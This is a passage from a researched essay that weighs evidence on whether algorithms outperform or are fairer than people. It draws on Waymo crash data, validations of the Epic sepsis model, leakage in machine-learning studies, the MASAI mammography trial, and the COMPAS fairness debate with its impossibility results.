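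Insurance claims are another baseline. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of drivers in general and 90% lower than those of people driving recent models, so better vehicles explain little of its advantage.

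*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026), a journalist's review of Waymo's crash reports, covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The journalist concluded that other drivers caused most of the 78 crashes, and that when Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always by being too cautious.

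In one such mistake, in October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its car was not hit. The police data don't count untouched vehicles either. But if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the comparison will leave out some of the harm they cause.

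None of this is likely to overturn the finding on injuries. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to do no better than human drivers.

### Whether deaths can be compared yet

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It includes fatal crashes under "serious injury or worse". That row contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which Waymo could not get a police report.

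At the 2013 rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper limit on their rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly equal to the human rate. With one death the limit would be about 1.7, and with three about 2.9. The data therefore cannot rule out that the cars kill people more often than human drivers do, although the sharp fall in serious injuries makes this unlikely. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles, and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.

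With so few deaths, a single disputed case can change the result. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. His death belongs in a count of every fatal crash that involves contact with a Waymo, but perhaps not in a count of deaths that Waymo caused.

### Predicting deaths from lesser crashes

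Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can measure them much sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 11 billion for deaths. For the same reason, the 6.1 million miles covered in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), driven with trained operators on board, were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the mildest classes of collision.

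Inferring deaths from injuries requires assuming that the machine's injury crashes are fatal about as often as people's. Waymo's figures give some reason to think they are fatal less often, since serious injuries fell by more than injuries in general. The mix of crashes has changed too. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's total.

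A rare fault could still raise the death rate without noticeably changing the rate of lesser crashes. Suppose a fleet avoids 80% of the deaths that human drivers cause, but occasionally fails to detect a person lying in the road, which adds one death per 100 million miles. Its death rate would be about 1.2 per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate of 1.09. Over the distance Waymo has driven, the fault would add only two or three crashes to the 183 injury crashes, too few for anyone to notice in the injury rate. Lesser crashes are therefore good evidence about the ordinary causes of death but weak evidence about new ones.

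### Simulated crashes

Simulation can test software on rare events without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

This is useful evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now. But every case in the sample began with a human error, so the test could not show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a person would not. A simulation can test for such crashes only if its designers think of the situation, or if it generates the situation by chance and models it realistically. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation alongside road tests, but expect uncertainty to remain.

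### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's total combines the miles driven by many versions of its software and hardware. The company points out that researchers commonly pool data like this, for instance when studying automatic braking systems from several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would reduce the statistical power of each part. Pooling is a sound way to estimate how many crashes the fleet has avoided so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

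Suppose Waymo's 271.3 million miles had been divided equally among ten versions. Even if the latest version had caused no deaths in its 27 million miles, the upper limit on its death rate, by the rule of three, would be about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Any tighter limit would require counting the older versions' miles and assuming that the update did not make the car more dangerous. Miles driven before the update cannot test that assumption, and pooling them with later miles can hide an increase in the death rate. If an update tripled the death rate and the fleet had driven 20 million of its 270 million miles since, the pooled rate would rise by only about 15%.

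Injury crashes are common enough to check each software version separately. In 27 million miles, human drivers would have about 100 injury crashes and Waymo about 18. An update that wiped out this advantage would show up within a few weeks, because the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about four million a week. Checking deaths for a version that really was 80% safer than human drivers would take the 580 million miles in the table above. At four million miles a week, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for almost three years.

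## Whether test results hold in use

Waymo's crash figures come from the streets where the company sells rides. Most claims that an algorithm outperforms people rest instead on a test done before anyone relied on the system, and an advantage measured in such a test can disappear in use for four reasons.

Suppose a tool that predicts which hospital patients will get worse has beaten doctors in a test. The hospital that buys it may have older and sicker patients than the one where it was tested. Such a difference between the cases in a test and those in use is called distribution shift. The test data may also have included information that revealed the answers, such as a prescription for a drug that doctors give only after making the diagnosis, a problem called leakage. Or the predictions may be accurate but have no effect, because nurses who get forty warnings a shift stop reading them. If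 the nurses do respond, their treatment changes which patients get worse, so records from before the tool was introduced no longer show what to expect.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

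*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Epic's documents gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In Michigan it was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the hospital's alert level, within the range Epic suggested, the model gave warnings in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%. About seven in eight warnings were false alarms. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients the model caught, so few patients stood to gain from the warning.

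Different patients are only part of the explanation. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and did not give the model credit for warnings that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. But the two figures partly measure different things, and Epic's is less useful to a hospital that wants to catch cases its doctors miss.

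A later study gives clearer evidence of shift because it compared the same model across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of this model.

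People, like models, can become less accurate in a new setting. A doctor who moves from a village clinic to a cancer ward will make more mistakes at first. A hospital therefore needs to know how well both the model and its staff perform on its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so its figures were about right this time.

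| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Alert score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The right alert score still depends on the hospital. If Michigan copied Emory's score of 37, it would miss many patients whom a score of 14 catches. The model's AUC is highest at MetroHealth, but its warnings are not the most reliable there, because sepsis is rarer. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. In Michigan these were 30% of sepsis cases. Nobody has yet shown whether version 2 reduces deaths. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version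 in August 2025.

### Answers that leak into the test

The first Epic model used whether the patient had received antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's suspicion. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a similar mistake in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The paper defines leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Because new cases lack this relationship, the model does worse on them.

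Leakage also occurs when the same people appear in both the training data and the test. In one study, researchers claimed their model could predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but they tested it on other images of patients it had trained on. In forecasting, researchers sometimes train a model on events that happened after the ones it is supposed to predict.

Unlike shift, leakage usually inflates only the machine's score. Suppose a tool diagnoses 70% of new patients correctly and doctors diagnose 75%. If 30% of the test patients were also in the training data, and the tool gets all of them right, it will score 79% and appear to beat the doctors.

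In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024 their list, on the Princeton University website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review found leakage in 156 of 171 law papers, and another found it in 18 of 122 brain imaging papers. These figures don't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors. They consider their 2023 count a minimum, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

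Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where four papers claimed that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once they corrected the errors in all four papers, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Readers could not have found these mistakes from the papers alone, so verifying a claim of superiority also requires the code and data.

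Testing a model on new patients at the hospital where it was developed helps to distinguish leakage from differences between hospitals. If accuracy falls even there, leakage is a likely cause. If it falls only at other hospitals, the patients or the records probably differ.

### What staff do with the output

A model can be accurate on the right patients and still not improve decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a randomised trial in which some doctors could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, while diagnosing written cases. They scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so its 18-point lead over doctors without it was a poor guide to how much it would help them. Newer models and better training might produce larger gains, but a higher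 score for the model alone would not show that they do.

People can also ignore the output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see which job programme a tool recommended for each unemployed person. The caseworkers mostly disregarded the recommendations. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge agreed with the risk score more often after seeing it, but made no fewer errors.

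Trusting the output too much causes different mistakes. Sánchez reports that people read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another study, after doctors had routinely used AI during colonoscopies, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without it. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. But if using AI did make the doctors worse, a hospital that later compares the AI with its unaided doctors will overestimate how much the AI adds.

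Other trials show that algorithms can help staff. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked suspicious spots during colonoscopies raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a marked spot may be easier than judging a suggested diagnosis.

How a hospital delivers a warning can also affect the results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised test, in an emergency department, of a sepsis warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The test cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist, so a hospital that copied only the warning might see a smaller improvement.

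### Predictions that change the outcome

When staff act on a prediction, they can change the outcome that researchers use to check it. In the 2026 sepsis study, patients counted as having sepsis only if their organ function had worsened and doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. A warning can prompt a doctor to order both the culture and the antibiotics. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 15 of whom would meet this definition without a warning. If the warnings lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 more, whose organ function has worsened for another reason, the hospital will record 25 cases of sepsis. The share of warnings counted as correct rises from 15% to 25%, although the model predicts no better.

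The better a hospital responds to a model's warnings, the less accurate the model will appear. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have got worse without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 30 of them, the records will show 90 false alarms instead of 60.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the warnings may have inflated version 2's accuracy. They consider a large distortion unlikely because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using warnings from version 1. But version 1 ran silently in the background during the comparison, so only version 2 could prompt doctors to order anything, and any inflation would favour version 2.

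Accurate predictions can also lead a school to help the wrong pupils. Suppose it can tutor 100 pupils, and tutoring cuts the dropout rate from 80% to 78% among those at the highest risk and from 40% to 20% among those at medium risk. If the school uses a model that ranks risk perfectly and tutors the 100 pupils at the top, it prevents 2 dropouts. It would prevent 20 by tutoring 100 pupils at medium risk instead.

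Liu, Raji and colleagues argue for evaluating predictive systems as interventions. An agency may buy a model because it predicts accurately, but using it changes how staff make decisions. The evaluation should therefore compare what happens to people when the agency uses the system with what would have happened under its best alternative. That alternative might be staff judgement, a simple rule about who gets priority, or spending the same money on more tutors.

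Liu, Raji and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether predictive systems improve outcomes in use. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts had little or no effect on the students. New Jersey jailed far fewer people before trial after it adopted risk scores, but Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of wider reforms by prosecutors.

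Their argument is convincing for courts, hospitals and welfare offices, where someone has to act on a prediction before it can help anyone. It matters less for driverless cars, since crash counts already measure an outcome. Accuracy tests are still necessary, because when a trial finds no benefit, the outcome alone does not show why. The model may have been wrong, the staff may have ignored it, or the help they offered may not have worked.

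### Breast screening in Sweden

The claim that AI improves breast screening has held up in a large randomized trial. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial assigned women at four sites either to this method or to one that used an AI program called Transpara. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial did not test AI alone.

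*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The false alarm counts below are the number of women called back minus the number of cancers found.

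| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this result is less certain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. This shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.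 Lund University's headline announcing fewer missed cancers is true of the women in the trial but overstated if read as a general effect.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation because cancers found at screening and interval cancers together totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The women were assigned at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the difference. Some of the extra 65 are probably cancers that standard reading would have found in a later round, and some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. If the AI mostly found cancers earlier, its group should have fewer cancers than the other group in later rounds. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

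The main findings don't have the problems that undermined the other claims. The women came from an ordinary screening programme, the interval cancers had not yet appeared when the AI scored the mammograms, and radiologists used the program as they would in practice. The comparison group had no AI, so the researchers could also see what would have happened without it.

Another country might still get different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI reduced the share of women called back by 20% in a Danish programme and raised it by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes the difference to each programme's rules for which scores lead to a second reading and how to settle disagreements. Those rules also determine how much work the AI saves, so a clinic that buys the program cannot assume it will reduce work by 44%.

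### What each kind of study can show

The first four designs below run from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Monitoring comes last because it begins after adoption, not because it gives stronger evidence than a trial.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Score the model on cases set aside from its original data | Accuracy on similar cases, if nothing leaked | Other places, staff behaviour, effects on people |
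| Outside validation | Score it on cases from somewhere else | Whether accuracy survives a change of place | Staff behaviour, effects on people |
| Silent running | Run it on live cases without showing staff the output | Accuracy with the information available at the time, next to staff decisions on the same cases | How staff would respond, effects on people |
| Randomised trial | Decide by lottery where staff use it | Its effect on decisions and outcomes | Other places, later versions, very rare harms |
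| Monitoring | Track results after adoption | Decline over time, unexpected failures | What would have happened without it |

Most published medical models have only the weaker kinds of evidence. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain that many researchers test a model only on held-out cases from the population it was trained on, which shows little about how it would perform at other hospitals. They recommend treating such results as the best a model could achieve under ideal conditions.

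Running a model silently, with its predictions hidden from staff, is an easy way to catch leakage of future information, because the model has to make its prediction before anyone knows the outcome. A court that did this with a bail tool would still not know how the defendants it jailed would have behaved if released. It is best to run a system silently before staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently at the same time, but the hospitals needed the warnings to care for patients.

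Monitoring is necessary because even a good trial result can go out of date. Cabitza and colleagues list changes in patients, laboratory equipment and the definitions of diseases, any of which can make a model less accurate. These changes usually happen gradually, whereas an enemy in war may change its behaviour to defeat a system. Monitoring is difficult because the system's own warnings affect the records. A hospital could keep a fair comparison going by hiding the warnings for a small random share of patients, but this becomes hard to justify once a trial has shown that the warnings help.

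MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara on women who joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A clinic that installs a later version can check within months whether its radiologists are still finding more cancers than before, but counting the cancers they missed will take about two years of follow-up.

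## Fairer by which measure, and fairer than whom

A system that stays accurate in use can still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. Supporters of algorithms often claim that a machine will treat everyone alike because it has no prejudices. Researchers need a measure of fairness to test that claim, and a 2016 dispute about COMPAS showed that the same scores can be fair by one sensible measure and unfair by another.

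### The dispute over COMPAS

Larson, Mattu and colleagues investigated COMPAS for ProPublica, an American news organisation, and described their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). They obtained the scores of everyone assessed with COMPAS in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept only the people scored before trial, matched them with later arrests, and counted any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table shows the results for Black and White defendants with two years of records.

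| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rated higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Rated low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that, among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants. Among people who were rearrested, it had given low scores to White defendants far more often than to Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

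Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, instead compared positive predictive values, the share of people rated higher risk who were rearrested. That share was about the same in both groups, so a judge could read the rating the same way for everyone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity and confirms that COMPAS roughly had it, so each side was right on its own measure. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "higher risk" was too low, but Chouldechova found that the false positive and false negative rates still differed considerably between the groups when only scores above 7 counted as higher risk.

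*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many people who reoffended, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This does little damage to ProPublica's main finding, which concerned false positive and false negative rates. The mistake hardly affects those rates because each covers only people with the same outcome. It does affect predictive values. With ProPublica's overall error rates and the corrected base rate, about 52% of the people rated higher risk would have been rearrested, instead of 61%.

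The effect of the gap in false positives depends on how a court uses the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone rated higher risk. If that penalty were 12 months and everyone else got 2, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than White defendants. If a higher score led to counselling instead of jail, the same gap would mean that these Black defendants got more help.

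### Why both measures cannot be equal

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate in a group, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The true positives make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and the false positives make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Putting these together gives

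FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates have to differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The false positive rate is then 40% in the first group (200 of 500 people) and about 17% in the second (120 of 700).

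| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged people | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40%, matching the first group's, by flagging another 160 people who would not reoffend. But then only 39% of the people flagged in the second group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first. Judges would have good reason to take the flag less seriously for the second group, which Northpointe's measure is supposed to prevent.

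Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
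- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem says that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. To see why, let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of people who do not. Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate:

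*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, and therefore (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p* × (1 − *x*)

If *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, prediction is perfect and both sides are zero for any *p*. Otherwise *p*/(1 − *p*) must equal *y*/(1 − *x*), so both groups must have the same base rate. Similarly, if a score nearly meets all three conditions, either its predictions must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal.

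Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but do not guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, but that score would be useless for telling people apart.

Both proofs apply to predictions made by people as well as computers, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. If two groups reoffend at different rates and a judge's predictions are equally reliable for both, the judge's error rates must differ between the groups. Unequal false positive rates are therefore a poor reason, on their own, to prefer either the judge or the tool.

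### Which measure matters morally

The theorem leaves open which condition to give up. In *On statistical criteria of algorithmic fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical measures that fairness might require. He imagines two rooms of people who each carry a coin with a known bias. Somebody predicts heads for every coin that is more likely than not to land heads. Suppose room A holds 120 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 80 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. In room B, 100 people have coins with a 60% chance of heads and 100 have coins with a 40% chance.

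| Expected results | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor has all the information about each coin and applies one rule to everyone, so it is hard to see whom its predictions treat unfairly. Yet they satisfy only calibration, and the error rates and predictive values differ between the rooms even though the base rates are equal. Hedden reasons that if a perfectly fair predictor can violate the other measures, fairness cannot require them.

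The example is persuasive about coins, but a court doesn't know a defendant's true risk, and a score calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to crime. A careless score can also be calibrated. Suppose half of a group has an 80% risk of reoffending and the other half 20%. A tool that ignores the difference and gives everyone 50% is calibrated, but a court that jails anyone above 40% would jail the low-risk half too. Hedden does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness, so even on his view, a company that shows only that its tool is calibrated has not shown that it is fair.

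In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defends a measure closer to ProPublica's. She argues that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a person, while fairness concerns how the judge should treat them. A decision rule that produces more false positives per false negative for one group than for another suggests that the interests of the first group's innocent members count for less. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, compared with 0.76 to 1 among White defendants.

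The coin example is also a reply to Hellman. The predictor applies the same rule and gives each error the same weight in both rooms, but it makes three false positives for every false negative in room A and one in room B, because the rooms contain different mixtures of coins. An unequal ratio can arise, then, without anyone valuing one group less. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof, and the example does not refute that claim. A court that finds an unequal ratio should look for its cause, which might be a biased label, missing information about one group, or a different distribution of risk in each group.

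Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, doubts that any such measure can settle whether an algorithm is fair. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness belongs to the whole institution that makes a decision, and that we can learn little from an algorithm's statistics about what happens to people. His best example is Kentucky, where release rates rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants after the state introduced risk assessment. The score was not more racially biased than the judges had been, and within a county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the score with a larger increase in leniency than judges in racially mixed urban areas, which no audit of the score alone could have predicted.

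Narayanan also thinks that comparing groups distracts from what an institution owes to everyone. If COMPAS had made equal errors for Black and White defendants, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they have not committed. He cites Stevenson and Mayson, who asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing tool can identify people risky enough to justify detention. Vendors of hiring software advertise bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background, and a product like that could be unfair to everyone it rejects even if it treated every race equally.

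This is a strong argument against treating a bias audit as a certificate of fairness, but a weaker one against measuring bias. A court choosing between two tools needs to know how each tool's errors are distributed across groups. Researchers uncovered the problem with the hospital algorithm, which predicted cost instead of illness, by comparing Black and White patients with equal scores. Narayanan himself accepts such measures as diagnostics that can warn of a discriminatory system. Statistics are also more informative about a system that acts on its own, with no judge between the score and the outcome.

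Whoever claims that an algorithm is fairer should choose a measure before seeing the results, and report the other measures too if they give different results. Testing the claim doesn't require deciding which of the three measures is right.

### What "fairer than people" requires

A fair comparison uses the same measure for the algorithm and the humans. Suppose a company reports that its tool has equal predictive values for two races and that judges have unequal false positive rates. The tool and the judges could each have both properties, so these findings do not show that either is fairer.

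The comparison also has to use the same cases for the human and the algorithm. False positive rates depend on the base rate, so a judge who hears serious felonies and a tool tested on minor offences could show different racial gaps even if they assessed risk in the same way. Researchers must also treat missing outcomes the same way for both, because correcting for them for only one of them can create a difference or hide one.

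Arnold, Dobbie and Hull come closest to meeting these conditions, in separate papers on judges and on algorithms in New York City. They measure discrimination as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would miss court or be rearrested if released. The measure averages the gap among people who would misbehave and the gap among people who would not, weighted by the size of each group. It is therefore the same kind of measure as ProPublica's error rates, and a calibrated score can still show discrimination by it.

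Since no one can observe whether jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of judges. For each race, they plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share the judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an average misconduct risk of about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. No judge releases everyone, so these figures depend on the line continuing in the same way beyond the observed release rates, although some judges release 85% or more.

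New York's judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. In what Arnold and colleagues call their most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap remain between defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the rest reflects differences in risk. About 87% of judges treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently, and the gap was larger among strict judges and smaller among new ones. The researchers found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

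In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), the same authors, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, trained a machine-learning model on the city's released defendants without using race, ethnicity or gender. They applied it to 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013 and set its threshold to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released. They also tried a simpler model based on a widely used risk tool. The table gives white release rates minus Black release rates, in percentage points. The simpler model's overall gap is calculated from the share the paper reports.

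| Decider | All defendants | Defendants with the same misconduct potential |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Machine-learning model | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Simpler model | 9.1 | 6.7 |

On this measure, the algorithms discriminated more than the judges did. The paper on algorithms does not make this comparison or test whether the difference could be due to chance, and the judges' figure is cautious, so the true difference may be smaller. But the table does not support the idea that removing race from the inputs makes a model fairer than a judge.

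The model's racial gap comes mostly from defendants who would miss court or be rearrested. The researchers estimate that it would release about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among people who would stay out of trouble, it would also release a larger share of white defendants, but the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only false positive rates, the measure behind ProPublica's headline, might have passed this model.

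These results seem to contradict the New York bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, which reported that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities. That study looked at the racial make-up of the people jailed, whereas Arnold and colleagues compare people with the same potential for misconduct. It also described what a city could achieve with a suitable rule, and a model with ordinary training and an ordinary threshold may not achieve that.

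### Building less discriminatory predictions

A model that isn't given race as an input can still discriminate through its other inputs. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that Black defendants in New York were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Past policing and prosecution could produce such a difference. Because prior convictions also predict misconduct, a model gives them weight, and Black defendants end up with higher scores than equally risky white defendants. Nearly all the inputs in the study shifted scores in the same direction.

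Their remedy is to adjust the inputs before training the model. Suppose that, among people with the same misconduct potential, Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants. The researchers would subtract half a conviction from every Black defendant's record, adjust every other input the same way, and then fit the model. Any linear model built on the adjusted inputs gives the two groups the same average score at equal misconduct potential.

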